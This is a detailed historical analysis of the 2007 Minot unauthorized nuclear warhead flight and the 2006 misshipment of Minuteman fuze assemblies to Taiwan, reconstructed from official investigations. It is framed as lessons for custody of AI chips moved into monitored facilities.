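# Custody failures in moving nuclear weapons and components, and their lessons for AI chip shipments

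## What is nuclear custody, and what went wrong in 2006 and 2007?

Nuclear custody is the responsibility for physically controlling a nuclear weapon, or a sensitive part of one, and a named person or unit holds it at all times. The United States Air Force, which keeps nuclear weapons for its bombers and land-based missiles, twice lost track of what it was moving in a period of about thirteen months. In August 2006, a military depot in Utah sent Taiwan four fuze assemblies for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries. In August 2007, a bomber carried six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana while everyone involved believed its missiles had none. Official inquiries treated both events as mistakes, not thefts.

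Some proposals for international agreements on AI would consolidate AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, by having owners hand them over to a limited number of monitored facilities. Very large numbers of valuable, near-identical chips would then move between holders who identify them mostly by labels and records. The Air Force's two failures happened during this kind of handling.

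### Custody and its handovers

Admiral Kirkland Donald's *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (2008) cites an Air Force instruction that defines custody procedures as responsibility for the "control of, transfer and movement of, and access to" nuclear weapons and components. In a custody transfer, one holder passes custody to the next, and both record the handover. Ideally, both sign for it after checking that the serial number on the object matches the number on the form.

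On a bomber base, four groups take charge of a weapon between storage and take-off. A breakout crew opens the storage building, a convoy crew tows the weapon to the aircraft, a crew chief accepts it there, and the aircrew accepts it before flight. According to the 2008 *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, the Air Force had once required a signed form with serial numbers at each handover. By 2007 it had dropped the form for bomber weapons but kept it for intercontinental missile warheads, on the grounds that those warheads routinely leave the base, whereas bomber weapons move only on base, for exercises. That reasoning did not fit well with the programme of flights that took cruise missiles from one base to another, although those missiles were supposed to carry no warheads.

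Physical verification means looking at the object itself to establish what it is, rather than reading a label, a plan or a record. A receiver who signs without doing this takes responsibility for the object but is still relying on what the giver believed it to be.

Records identify objects by stock number or serial number. A stock number identifies a type of item. Taiwan ordered four helicopter batteries under stock number 6140-01-290-6554, and any four batteries of that model would have filled the order. A serial number belongs to one particular object. Counting by stock number can confirm that a shelf holds four batteries, or at least four boxes labelled as batteries, but only a serial number check will reveal that a specific object is missing or in the wrong place. Reading either number off the packaging can lead to mistakes about the contents. At the Utah depot, Donald's team found missile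 nose-cone parts in containers marked with the stock number of the empty container, or with a packaging-instruction number in much the same format.

### The missile, the pylon and the nose cone

The weapon in the 2007 incident was the AGM-129 Advanced Cruise Missile, a winged, jet-powered missile that a B-52 bomber releases in flight. According to Major General Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, the Air Force's inquiry into the flight, the missile's weapon bay holds either a W80-1 nuclear warhead or a non-explosive payload for training or ferrying. Technicians fit the non-explosive payload when the Air Force wants to move the missile without the warhead.

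The two versions look the same from outside. To tell them apart, a handler shines a flashlight through a small window in the casing and reads the label inside, as Jane Vaynman describes in Arms Control Wonk's *Minot AFB Investigation, meet FOIA*. This check still relies on reading a marking, but the marking is inside the missile, so it cannot be separated from the payload the way a placard or a schedule can.

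Crews move these missiles in sets of six, mounted on a pylon that fits under one wing of a B-52. Each aircraft carries two pylons. Each pylon has its own number, and a build-up sheet lists the missiles and warheads on it by serial number. Staff scheduled the work by pylon, so a wrong pylon number meant the wrong six missiles.

In 2007 the Air Force was moving these missiles out of Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. Technicians there removed the warheads, and B-52s flew the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, a practice known as tactical ferry. According to Raaberg, planners preferred this to ground shipment because it would take 8 months instead of 24 and save 27,600 hours of labour and $1.6 million.

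Taiwan received a different kind of object, the Mk-12 forward section assembly. On the Minuteman III, the Air Force's land-based intercontinental missile, a cone called the re-entry vehicle carries a warhead back down through the atmosphere. The forward section is the nose of that cone and holds the fuze, which sets off the warhead at the right moment. The assembly contains no nuclear material, but its design is classified.

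### Who held what

Six organisations matter for what follows.

- The 5th Bomb Wing at Minot was one of the Air Force's two B-52 wings, and its 5th Munitions Squadron stored, maintained and scheduled the cruise missiles.
- The 2nd Bomb Wing at Barksdale was the other B-52 wing. It supplied the aircraft and crew for the 2007 flight and received the missiles.
- Three missile wings, at Minot, at F. E. Warren in Wyoming and at Malmstrom in Montana, maintained and operated the Minuteman III. At the time the Air Force called them space wings.
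- The Ogden Air Logistics Center at Hill Air Force Base in Utah managed and repaired Minuteman parts for the Air Force.
- The Defense Logistics Agency, a Pentagon agency outside the Air Force, supplies all the armed services. It ran the distribution depot at Hill, where a contractor, EG&G, did the warehouse work.
- The US Army Security Assistance Command administered the sale of the batteries to Taiwan.

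The Air Force controlled complete weapons and parts under separate systems. Each base had a munitions accountable systems officer, who recorded which complete weapons the base held and who had them. The forward section had no such officer. Air Force headquarters told Donald in April 2008 that it regarded the forward section as a service spare, which base supply staff accounted for in the Standard Base Supply System, the Air Force's general stock-keeping software. Until the late 1990s, a dedicated nuclear office in San Antonio had tracked the same part by serial number.

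The two incidents are evidence about two separate systems rather than repeated failures of one. One system was built around crews and checklists, and the other around stock records and shipping labels. Even perfect payload checks at Minot would not have caught a mislabelled box in a Utah warehouse.

### The two incidents

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 from Barksdale left Minot with twelve AGM-129 missiles under its wings. The movement plan called for inert payloads in all twelve, but the six on one pylon carried W80-1 warheads. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012) report in *Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment of Classified Missile Components*, a study from the Air Force's Air University, that the aircraft stood unguarded on the tarmac at Barksdale for nine hours. A Barksdale crew then came to collect the missiles, looked inside and found the warheads. Hans Kristensen estimates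 in *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* that the Air Force had not known the warheads were missing for nearly 36 hours. Raaberg concluded that the aircrew could not have armed or launched the missiles, though it could have jettisoned them in an emergency. The Air Force then inventoried its whole stockpile to look for further discrepancies, according to its *Air Force releases B-52 munitions transfer investigation results*.

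The Taiwan shipment began a year earlier, on 1 August 2006, when the depot at Hill sent what its staff believed were four helicopter batteries. The containers actually held four Mk-12 forward section assemblies. Three reached an aviation depot in Tainan on 25 October, and the fourth arrived on 9 November. In January 2007 the Defense Logistics Agency received a discrepancy report, the form on which a recipient states that a delivery is not what it ordered, but American officials did not establish what the containers held until March 2008. US staff in Taiwan secured the assemblies on 21 March and had them back at Hill four days later. Taiwan's military had held them for about 17 months.

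In both cases, people at the receiving end noticed the mistake first. The discovery at Barksdale raised alarm up the chain of command the same day, but Taiwan's complaint took fourteen months to do so.

### What the investigations can and cannot establish

Spencer and colleagues count six official investigations and reviews, which differ a good deal in purpose and in how much of their findings is public.

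Raaberg's inquiry is the fullest source on the Minot flight. The general in charge of Air Combat Command, which ran the bombers, appointed him on 31 August 2007, the day after the flight. Raaberg interviewed more than seventy witnesses and finished on 27 September. Two representatives of the Pentagon's inspector general joined him partway through to provide independent oversight. The original report is classified, but the Air Force released a redacted copy to Vaynman under freedom of information law after a two-year wait. The copy gives a candid account of how the munitions squadron scheduled its work, but much less detail on what the crews did between opening the storage building and take-off, because the censors removed most of that passage, along with the index of witnesses. Raaberg also had to assign accountability and prepare for disciplinary action, which probably drew his attention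 towards individuals and the two wings and away from headquarters.

An unclassified Defense Science Board report fills part of the gap. The task force that wrote it, led by General Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff, looked for systemic causes. Its account of the incident is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the classified inquiry for the rest, so agreement between the two on the sequence of events may add little confirmation. The Board also lists, step by step, the checks that crews should have made. It warns that the list describes the written directives as it understood them, not necessarily what teams did day to day.

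A third Minot review, the Air Force's Blue Ribbon Review under Major General Polly Peyer, examined policies, organisation and training across the service. Its executive summary is public. Kristensen, a long-standing analyst of nuclear forces, argues that the reviews lacked independence because the reviewers had an interest in promoting the nuclear mission as well as scrutinising it. He says they therefore recommended reviving the bombers' nuclear role and never considered the simpler remedy of taking nuclear weapons off bomber bases. His objection is a good reason to question the recommendations, but it gives little reason to doubt the reviews' chronology, which he relies on himself.

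The Taiwan evidence is less complete. According to Spencer and colleagues, Defense Secretary Robert Gates had lost confidence in the Air Force's ability to examine itself, so he gave the inquiry to Donald, the Navy admiral in charge of naval nuclear propulsion. Donald had twenty investigators, supported by naval intelligence and criminal investigators. They visited the bases, re-enacted the shipping and receiving steps with mock shipments, and forensically inspected the four returned assemblies, using three others that had never left American custody as a control. The public version of the report covers warehouse practice well. But the government redacted most entries in the timeline and nearly all of the counterintelligence section, so the public cannot learn from it whether anyone in Taiwan examined the assemblies.

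Donald also found that the Air Force could not say exactly how many Mk-12 forward sections it had, because its records of manufacture, use and disposal were incomplete. After the discovery in Taiwan, another assembly turned up in unclassified storage under the stock number of a different battery. Nobody has therefore shown that the four assemblies returned from Taiwan were all that went astray.

Two of the remaining reviews concern institutions more than events. After Donald reported, Gates asked James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defense and energy, how the Pentagon should organise its care of nuclear weapons. Schlesinger's task force reported on the Air Force in September 2008 and on the whole department in December. Because of this mandate, its reports are a source on leadership and oversight, but a poor one on who did what in a storage building. Air Force headquarters combined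 the various recommendations in a plan in October 2008.

For the 2012 Air University study, Spencer and colleagues held two workshops and conducted more than 100 interviews with people who had played a part in the nuclear mission since 1986. They did not reinvestigate either incident. Interviewees spoke on condition that they not be quoted by name, and the Air Force's own nuclear directorate paid for the work. Spencer and colleagues concede that they could not do a true root cause analysis, because nobody can go back, change a decision and see whether the outcome changes. The study gives a more continuous account of the Taiwan shipment than the censored Donald report, but cites no documents for the individual steps. It also dates the Minot flight to 31 August, where Raaberg and the Defense Science Board both have 30 August. This small slip is a reason for some caution about details of the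 Taiwan shipment that appear only in the study.

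## How did six nuclear warheads leave Minot unnoticed?

Technicians at Minot removed the warheads from one pylon of cruise missiles, but a handling team then towed a different pylon, with its warheads still installed, to the aircraft. The mix-up began with a scheduling error two weeks before the flight. Several people were required to look inside the missiles between the storage building and take-off, and any one of them would have found the error, but none of them looked inside a missile on that pylon.

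### How the wrong pylon stayed on the list

The original plan for the flight named two pylons, G2203 and G2377. In mid-August someone in the weapons maintenance shop, probably its head according to Raaberg, replaced G2203 with G2358. The Defense Science Board says G2358 was chosen because its missiles' limited-life components, which technicians have to replace by a set date, were closer to expiring. The shop removed the warheads from G2358 and G2377 but left them in G2203.

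The people who did the towing never heard about the swap. The munitions squadron had a printed weekly schedule with a detailed job list attached, but supervisors worked from PowerPoint slides that a very junior airman prepared for meetings. Raaberg found that nobody followed the printed schedule, not even the squadron commander, and that shop chiefs came to planning meetings with blank notebooks. He traced the error through the following steps.

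- On 15 and 16 August, supervisors planned the next week's work. The head of weapons maintenance stayed away and sent a stand-in without instructions. The slides listed G2203 and G2377, under a standard job type that left out some of the tasks needed for a ferry flight. The shops' representatives signed the cover sheet.
- After they had signed, the maintenance shop ordered the swap. Schedulers changed the job list but not the slides, and nobody documented or approved the change.
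- On 21 August, G2358 and G2377 were in the maintenance building, as the swap required.
- On 22 August, the slides for the following week listed G2203 and G2377 for transport to the aircraft. The squadron's operations officer approved them.
- On 23 August, supervisors hurried through the last meeting of the week because of a planned power cut. The chief of the weapons handling section noted down the two pylon numbers from the slides and copied them onto a whiteboard in his office.

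The sources disagree about which document recorded the pylon swap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) says it appeared on the informal slides but not on the official schedule. The Defense Science Board says the opposite, that the change was in the movement plan but missing from the documents used for daily work. Raaberg's summary passages are muddled, but his chronology supports the Board, since it has the new pylon on the printed job list and the old one on the slides.

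By the week of the flight, however, the old number had passed from the slides into the wing's formal schedule, which the wing commander approved. On 29 August the team therefore fetched the pylon on the approved list. Anyone who checked the pylon's number against the schedule would have found a match. To discover the mistake, someone had to look at the payloads or a record of them.

### The two days by the clock

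Most of the times below come from an Air Force timeline, *Sequence of Events*, and Raaberg supplies those for the second shelter.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August, 8:20 a.m. | The handling team opens the first shelter at Minot and brings out G2377, with inert payloads |
| 8:49 a.m. | The team opens the second shelter, which holds G2203 |
| 9:12 a.m. | A tractor pulls G2203 out, with six warheads |
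| 9:25 a.m. | Munitions control approves the tow, and both pylons leave the storage area |
| 9:44 a.m. | Both pylons are beside the B-52 |
| 10:14 a.m. to 5:12 p.m. | A load crew attaches them to the wings |
| 30 August, 6:45 a.m. | The aircrew arrives |
| 8:40 a.m. | The B-52 takes off |
| 11:23 a.m. | It lands at Barksdale |
| 7:20 to 8:37 p.m. | Ground staff take the pylons off the aircraft |
| 8:37 to 8:50 p.m. | A handling crew identifies the warheads and sets up a guard |
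| 11:00 p.m. | The pylon is in secure storage |

The weapons were loaded on 29 August and flown on 30 August, not on 31 August as Spencer and colleagues state. Gilmore (2007), in *Air Force Investigates Alleged Nuke Transfer, Pentagon Spokesman Says*, records that a Pentagon spokesman told reporters on 5 September that the error had happened "last Thursday", which was 30 August. The first press reports were uncertain about the number of weapons. Kristensen (2007), in *Flying Nuclear Bombs*, repeated a figure of five missiles but noted that some people said six. The later inquiries all give the number as six.

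The Air Force did not notice the warheads were missing for about 35 and a half hours, from when G2203 left its shelter to the end of unloading at Barksdale. That is slightly less than the 36 hours most accounts give.

### In the weapons storage area

At Minot one handling team did the work of both the breakout crew and the convoy crew, and its members worked side by side.

The first two people to enter a shelter had to carry out a Missile Safe Status Check on every missile inside before anyone did other work. This meant reading the payload label through the small window in each missile, confirming that the missile indicated "safe", and looking for damage and leaking fuel. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the stencil on a live warhead read "nuclear", while a ferry payload was white and read "tactical ferry", so a proper look at any missile on G2203 would have ended the operation.

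The Board estimated that the status check for a shelter should take about 45 minutes. The shelter that held pylon G2203 had been open for only 22 minutes when the tractor pulled the pylon out. It contained five loaded pylons with thirty missiles in total, so a full check in that time would have left about 44 seconds per missile. Raaberg concluded that this was not enough, although he acknowledged that the sergeants may have looked for obvious damage or leaks.

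The testimony about those 22 minutes conflicts. The man in charge said he had told two colleagues to check G2203 while he helped inspect the other four pylons. One of the two, who was new to the job, denied that anyone had given him this task and said his role was to get the doors open. Raaberg found him credible. Another witness saw nobody carrying a flashlight, and Arms Control Wonk pointed out that nobody could have read the labels without one. One team member noticed the missing flashlight at the time and asked whether G2203 was "good to go", and a colleague answered that it was. At least two of the team invoked their right to silence, so the public evidence does not establish who, if anyone, believed the check was complete.

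Minot had a warning about this task on 25 June, when a two-person handling crew there failed a no-notice test of shelter access and the status check. The sergeant on that crew did the same job on 29 August.

The tow drivers had a separate duty to verify the payload before they hooked up a pylon. The Board found that breakout and convoy crews had got into the habit of working at the same time to save effort, so a driver would connect his tractor while colleagues were still checking missiles. Some witnesses told Raaberg that a driver could then skip his own check if he confirmed that the others had finished theirs. Raaberg found no credible evidence that either driver had confirmed this. The driver of G2377 admitted that he did not check because he was sure, correctly, that the load was inert.

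#### The missing signs

Air Force rules required units to mark inert missiles visibly but did not specify how. According to the Board, Minot had once put placards on several sides of a pylon and orange cones around it, but by 2007 it used only a single sheet of paper. Raaberg instead describes two sheets reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE", one taped to each side of the pylon. He is probably right about G2377, since he had surveillance photographs of both pylons on their way out. He also found that the number and position of the sheets had never been consistent.

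The sheets marked the inert pylons, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008) says they showed which pylons held live weapons. The warning on G2203 was therefore the absence of a sign. Raaberg called it "simply baffling" that the team could tow out one pylon with signs and another without them and not notice the difference. It is perhaps less baffling if the crews knew that the signs were put up haphazardly, since a missing sheet could then just mean that someone had forgotten it or that it had fallen off.

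#### Live and inert missiles under one roof

Minot also stored live and inert missiles together, which Spencer and colleagues attribute to limited storage space. They report that the Air Force had prohibited the practice until at least 1992 and had no record of when the policy changed. Raaberg disagrees, writing that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers during the Cold War, regularly mixed loads when preparing for tests, training and ferry flights, and that the rules allowed this if the unit marked the loads to tell them apart. The public sources do not settle which history is correct, but Raaberg and Spencer and colleagues agree that mixed storage was allowed in 2007.

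The practice was probably not the immediate cause of the error, because the two pylons came from different shelters and nobody picked up the wrong one from a mixed row. But if the rules had required separate storage, the handling team would have had to open a shelter reserved for live weapons to fetch a supposedly inert load, and someone might have asked why.

#### A warning by telephone

One person objected before G2203 left the storage area. While the tow team was at the shelters, the deputy head of the handling section called the chief of the maintenance bay and mentioned that the team was moving G2203 and G2377. She told him that G2203 had not been through her shop and was not ready, and he promised to get back to her.

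He then looked at a ferry schedule on a shared computer drive and did not find G2203 on it. He called the tow team leader, who told him he had the wrong schedule and that the number was on the whiteboard. The deputy found another schedule that listed the pylon, checked the whiteboard, and was satisfied. He never called the bay chief back. Raaberg was certain she would have stopped the operation if he had.

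The deputy tried to confirm her warning, but he checked it only against schedules and notes that repeated the original mistake. He did not ask anyone at the shelter to shine a flashlight into one missile, which would have taken a minute at most.

Carl Levin, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, gave a slightly different account at the committee's February 2008 hearing, *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). He said a deputy maintenance chief spotted a discrepancy in the pylon numbers and failed to report it to his supervisor. Raaberg says the bay chief spotted the problem, which concerned the pylon's preparation rather than a mismatched number. Raaberg's account is the better guide because it is more detailed and draws on interviews with the people involved.

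#### Munitions control

Munitions control, the office that directs weapons movements on the base, was responsible for the last check inside the storage area. The controller on duty had to confirm the status of both pylons before he approved the tow. He could have used either the office's tracking program or the pylon's build-up sheet. The program correctly showed warheads in all six missiles on G2203, and still did when Raaberg wrote his report.

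The controller approved the tow at 9:25 without consulting the program. He testified that he had no training in verifying ferry pylons, and his supervisor confirmed never having taught the controllers to do so. This is hard to reconcile with Raaberg's statement elsewhere in the report that the controllers had been taught to use the program. The supervisor's account seems the stronger evidence because it went against his own interest.

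The pylons then passed a security checkpoint, where, according to Spencer and colleagues, nobody examined them because everyone presumed that they were not nuclear.

### At the aircraft

The sources conflict most over what the ground staff at the aircraft had to do, but the duties of the load crew, who attached the pylons to the wings, are fairly clear. Raaberg cites the technical manuals, which did not require load crews to check which payload a missile held. They had to confirm that the arming device on each missile showed a white "S" for safe, and they did. The six live missiles passed this check too, so it could not distinguish live missiles from inert ones. Spencer and colleagues add that the loading checklist had included the full status check until someone removed it within the previous ten years.

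The Defense Science Board lists the crew chief, who looks after the aircraft on the ground, among those who had to verify the payloads before accepting the load. But Spencer and colleagues report that he signed for the missiles under a local Minot procedure, and had no training in nuclear weapons and no technical order that required him to check. At Barksdale, a load team chief with nuclear knowledge signed instead.

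Part of the difference may come from the Board's reliance on written directives. Spencer and colleagues also disagree with the Board about the rule itself. They think the requirements were looser because everyone expected an inert load, while the Board insists that one checklist applied to every nuclear-capable missile, whatever was inside. At the hearing, Levin read out a long list of failed checks, and Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell, the Air Force's head of operations, agreed that it was "pretty accurate". The list did not mention the crew chief. It seems most likely that the Board read the directives correctly but nobody at Minot had turned them into an actual task for the crew chief.

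Even people assigned to check the payload were unsure what the task meant. The Board interviewed other crews and found that some did not think the instruction to "verify which payload is installed" required them to physically look at it.

Signed serial-number handovers might have helped, but the Air Force had kept them only for intercontinental missile warheads. Raaberg found a 1978 weapons transfer form for aircraft that was still available on an Air Force website, but nobody seemed to use it. Air Combat Command's order for the ferry flight programme also required each pylon's build-up sheet to travel with its paperwork. The maintenance shop left out the sheet for pylon G2203, which would have shown the serial numbers of six W80-1 warheads.

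#### The navigator's spot check

The Barksdale aircrew reached the B-52 at 6:45 the next morning. The instructor radar navigator had to verify the payload and safe status of all twelve missiles but looked at only one, on the right-hand pylon, G2377. That missile's payload was inert, as expected.

All six missiles on each pylon carried the same load, so checking one missile per pylon would have revealed the warheads. Checking a single missile at random would have had an even chance of finding them. The navigator told investigators that crews learned to do only spot checks, and leaders at Barksdale confirmed that some squadron members had that habit. Most witnesses Raaberg interviewed said that even a spot check should have covered both pylons. The aircraft commander was also supposed to confirm that the aircraft's log contained an entry for the weapons check, but did not.

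The squadron had also sent the minimum crew, without a second weapons-qualified navigator to inspect the missiles. Raaberg believed that a Minot aircrew would have caught the mistake, because Minot trained its crews to check every missile and usually sent a full crew. He may be right, but nobody can test the claim, and Minot's ground staff had just missed the same warheads several times.

Official counts of the failures differ because they cover different things. Major General Richard Newton, who presented the findings to the press, listed five procedures broken between the opening of the shelters and take-off. Spencer and colleagues count six mistakes, including the scheduling error, the labelling and the crew chief's signature. Raaberg told the Senate Armed Services Committee that about ten people had broken the five procedures and that another ten to fifteen had a part in the scheduling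 errors.

### The hours on the ground and the discovery

The two pylons stood on or beside the B-52 at Minot for almost 23 hours. After the flight, they spent more than nine hours on the ground at Barksdale before anyone identified the warheads. The six nuclear weapons were therefore on the two flight lines for about 32 hours without the special guard they required. Darnell confirmed at the hearing that Minot had not provided the extra security forces. Nobody had asked for them because nobody knew the warheads were there.

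Ground staff at Barksdale began to take the pylons off at 7:20 p.m. They handled the missiles for more than an hour and, like the load crew at Minot, didn't notice the warheads. A team of five munitions airmen then came to move the missiles into storage. One of them saw something wrong on the left pylon and called a supervisor, who shone a flashlight through the window of one missile and saw a nuclear warhead. The team checked the other missiles and found five more.

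This moment almost certainly came after the unloading. The Air Force timeline, the Defense Science Board and Levin all place it as the crew prepared to tow the missiles away, while *Misplaced Nukes* places it before the unloading.

The five airmen called their superiors and guarded the area until security forces arrived. Senior members of the wing were at a dinner for newly promoted sergeants when they heard of an emergency on the flight line. The pylon was moved to a secure building by 11 p.m., with thunderstorms within 25 miles.

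The Barksdale crew had no special reason for suspicion. Like the Minot team, they expected inert missiles, and they were doing the same routine job in reverse. They found the warheads because they followed the checklist. This is evidence that the check worked, and that a crew could carry it out properly on a dull task when it believed the load was harmless.

### Were the weapons ever unsecured, and how dangerous was the flight?

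The Air Force said publicly that the weapons had been safe throughout. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007), Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne made "a one-time exception" to the policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he also said "there was never an unsafe condition". Darnell repeated this to the Senate committee and added that the weapons had been secure and always in the hands of American airmen.

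Levin asked Darnell whether the pilots knew they were carrying nuclear weapons. Darnell said they did not, and that he had only meant the weapons never went from the aircraft to anywhere else. He also accepted that the lack of extra security at Minot was a significant shortfall.

*Misplaced Nukes* nevertheless states that the warheads "were never unsecured". This is true only in the sense that they stayed on Air Force bases and an Air Force aircraft, with whatever protection the flight lines normally had. They lacked the protection that the Air Force considers necessary for nuclear weapons. No one was exercising meaningful custody of them either, because the people who accepted the load thought it was something else.

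The argument at the hearing was about plutonium. Nobody suggested that the warheads, which had no electrical power in flight, could have produced a nuclear explosion by accident. Levin feared that if the crew had jettisoned the missiles in an emergency, the warheads might have scattered plutonium for miles when they hit the ground. Senator John Warner took the opposite view, and Darnell agreed with him that the public had never been in danger and would not have been even if the weapons had fallen. But when Levin pressed him on plutonium, Darnell said he did not know.

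General Larry Welch, who had led the Defense Science Board's inquiry, said that plutonium could escape only if the warhead's conventional explosive detonated, and that he could not imagine how a fall would cause this. Levin then asked why such weapons needed special guards. Welch replied that someone with access to a warhead could set off the explosive deliberately.

Levin and Senator Bill Nelson pointed to a 1966 crash in Spain that had spread plutonium over a wide area. Levin at first argued that this had happened without any detonation, but he corrected himself in written questions after the hearing. The conventional explosive in two of the bombs had gone off when they hit the ground, so the precedent is weaker than it sounded. The Air Force replied that the W80 uses a newer, insensitive explosive, which is designed to decompose in a fire rather than detonate.

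But the written answers were also more cautious than what the generals had said in person. The Air Force put the chance that crushing or puncture in an aircraft accident would release plutonium at "very small, albeit not zero", and conceded that some plutonium might melt in a fire. Warner's claim that there was no danger to the public was therefore too strong, though the miles of contamination Levin described were unlikely.

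The warhead's physical design kept the danger low, as it would have on an authorised flight. The mistake added risk because the Air Force did not know the missiles carried nuclear warheads. In an emergency, the pilots would have decided whether to drop the pylons believing they held only inert missiles. If they had dropped them, the first people to reach the wreckage might not have known what was in it. For 32 hours on the ground, the weapons also lacked protection against deliberate interference, which Welch considered the main concern. There is no evidence that anyone tried to reach them, and it probably helped that outsiders did not know about the warheads either.

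## How did missile fuzes reach Taiwan as helicopter batteries?

Warehouse staff in Utah gave the stock number of a helicopter battery to four unopened containers of classified fuze assemblies for Minuteman missiles. Some sixteen months later, the depot sent the containers to Taiwan to fill an order for batteries. Taiwan complained, but American officials thought it had received the wrong kind of battery and told it to get rid of the shipment. The Minot warheads were missing for a day and a half, whereas the fuzes were missing for three years, from March 2005 to March 2008, and spent nearly half of that time on a shelf at an American air base.

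Donald's report is the best source for dates and findings. It runs to almost 200 pages, according to *Donald Report*, Lewis's post on the Arms Control Wonk website, which obtained the document under freedom of information law. But censors removed every timeline entry before 16 June 2006, so the released version doesn't explain how the fuzes came to be shipped as batteries. That explanation comes mostly from Spencer and colleagues. The Air Force's announcement, *DOD officials identify error in shipment to Taiwan* (Randolph), confirms that the assemblies left F. E. Warren Air Force Base for Hill in March 2005.

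| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | A stock-levelling program orders ten more assemblies for F. E. Warren | Spencer and colleagues |
| March 2005 | The ten arrive, and four days later an item manager orders four back to Hill | Spencer and colleagues |
| After the four reach Hill | Warehouse staff mark the unopened containers as helicopter batteries | Spencer and colleagues |
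| 16 June 2006 | The depot at Hill receives Taiwan's order for four batteries | Donald |
| 1 August 2006 | The depot begins the shipment | Donald |
| 25 October 2006 | Three containers reach Tainan | Donald |
| 9 November 2006 | The fourth container reaches Tainan | Donald |
| 19 January 2007 | Date of the paper discrepancy report | Donald |
| 5 June 2007 | The US Army's sales command follows up for the first time | Donald |
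| 21 March 2008 | US staff in Taiwan secure the assemblies | Donald |
| 25 March 2008 | The assemblies are back at Hill | Donald |

### The order to send four back

Twice a year the Air Force ran Readiness Based Leveling, in which software adjusted stocks of parts across its bases. In February 2005, according to Spencer and colleagues, the software calculated that F. E. Warren needed eleven Mk-12 forward section assemblies. The base had one, so the software ordered ten more. Federal Express delivered them in March by a special ground service. Base staff received them properly and put them in the segregated store for controlled items. The supply system could evidently handle this part when the receiving staff followed procedure.

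Four days later an item manager at Hill, a junior civilian with three months in the job, decided that F. E. Warren now had too many and told the base to send four to the depot. Spencer and colleagues do not count this decision among the mistakes that led to the shipment. The public evidence does not show whether the software or the item manager better estimated the base's needs. The decision added another handover for parts that were already in the right place. Donald found that item managers had inadequate and inconsistent training, much of it on the job, for a complicated set of old computer systems that took experience to use.

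The traffic office at F. E. Warren put the paperwork for the four assemblies inside their containers, as the procedure for these classified parts required. It should also have marked the stock number on the outside, but did not. The recipient had to open each container, read the documents, check the contents, sign a receipt and send it back. Putting the paperwork inside presumably kept a description of a classified part out of sight in transit, but it also meant the recipient could not be sure what had arrived without opening the container.

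### How the fuzes became batteries

The containers went to the depot's unclassified warehouse, possibly in part because of an old delivery address. Hill had once used a single address code, FB2029, for everything it received, classified or not. When the Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency merged their warehouse work at Hill, following a 1995 decision, the agency introduced one code for unclassified deliveries and another, SW3220, for classified ones. The item managers for the forward section should have entered the new classified code in the system that lists where bases should return repairable parts, but Donald found that they never did.

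By 2005 the address had probably been wrong for years. The uncensored text of Donald's report does not describe how the depot routed boxes that carried the old code. Most likely, the address gave receiving staff no sign that these four boxes belonged in the classified area.

Defense Logistics Agency rules also required staff of EG&G, the warehouse contractor, to open any container that arrived without the standard stock number marking and identify the contents. F. E. Warren had omitted that marking, so staff at Hill should have opened the containers and checked. Donald found that receiving staff did not open such containers, and that errors of this kind contributed to the Taiwan shipment.

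According to Spencer and colleagues, warehouse staff at some later point tried to scan the barcode on the unopened packaging, but the scan produced no stock number, for reasons nobody has established. The staff then used the hazard classification as the item's name and picked a stock number to go with it, which belonged to a helicopter battery. They marked the containers accordingly and shelved them.

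Spencer and colleagues call the choice of number arbitrary. The choice of that particular battery probably was, but there may have been a better reason to think the containers held some kind of battery. Arms Control Today's *Taiwan Fuse Shipment Reveals Nuclear Security Gaps* notes that the fuze runs on its own battery, so a hazard label for the shipment could well have described one.

This explanation fits Donald's finding that Air Force units had no consistent way to obtain safety data sheets, the documents that describe a product's hazards. The Air Force catalogue did not list the forward section as hazardous, and no sheet specific to it was available for the March 2005 shipment. Someone at F. E. Warren may have used a battery's hazard details instead, and the depot may then have mistaken them for a description of the whole object. No public source confirms this, but it would explain why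 people who had never seen the contents concluded that they were a battery.

#### Old markings on reused containers

Markings at the depot were unreliable. The Air Force reused the forward section's shipping containers, and in 2008 Donald's team found some at Hill with outdated markings from earlier use. In a storage room at the base's missile workshop, the team photographed containers tagged "empty", at least one of which had a part inside. At Minot, they found a piece of equipment whose inner and outer tags had different serial numbers.

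The rules caused some of the confusion. The packaging instruction for the forward section required packers to print the instruction's own number on the outside of the container. This was one of the numbers that looked like a stock number, and a separate Air Force instruction prohibited it on classified shipments, so packers could not obey both. The engineering office responsible for the missile had also told staff by email to re-mark Mk-12 containers, bypassing the formal process for changing technical orders.

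Leftover markings might explain the failed scan, though nobody has shown this. Either way, they gave warehouse staff a poor basis for guessing the contents. Donald's team also noted that the cataloguing system for missile parts was so complicated that receiving staff needed more technical knowledge than their training gave them. But opening one container would probably have stopped the error, since the paperwork was inside. Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne later acknowledged that the fuzes did not look like the batteries Taiwan had ordered, Arms Control Today reported.

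### Why nobody missed the four assemblies

F. E. Warren should have noticed something was wrong when no signed receipt came back. Agency rules required a depot that received classified parts to sign a receipt form and return a copy to the sender. If the sender had forgotten the form, the depot had to fill one out. Both duties depended on the depot knowing that the shipment was classified. At Hill the documents were inside containers that nobody had opened, so the staff did not see a form or have an obvious reason to fill one out.

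Spencer and colleagues report that F. E. Warren was required to follow up on the missing receipt but did not. This was probably the best chance to recover the assemblies easily. A phone call in the spring of 2005 would have prompted a search for four containers that were still in Utah, more than a year before Taiwan's order arrived.

The depot also kept a file of reports of shipment, which gave notice that classified parts were on their way. Donald's team found that the file was not in date order and was still full of reports for shipments that had already arrived. Anyone looking for an overdue delivery would have had to search through the completed ones.

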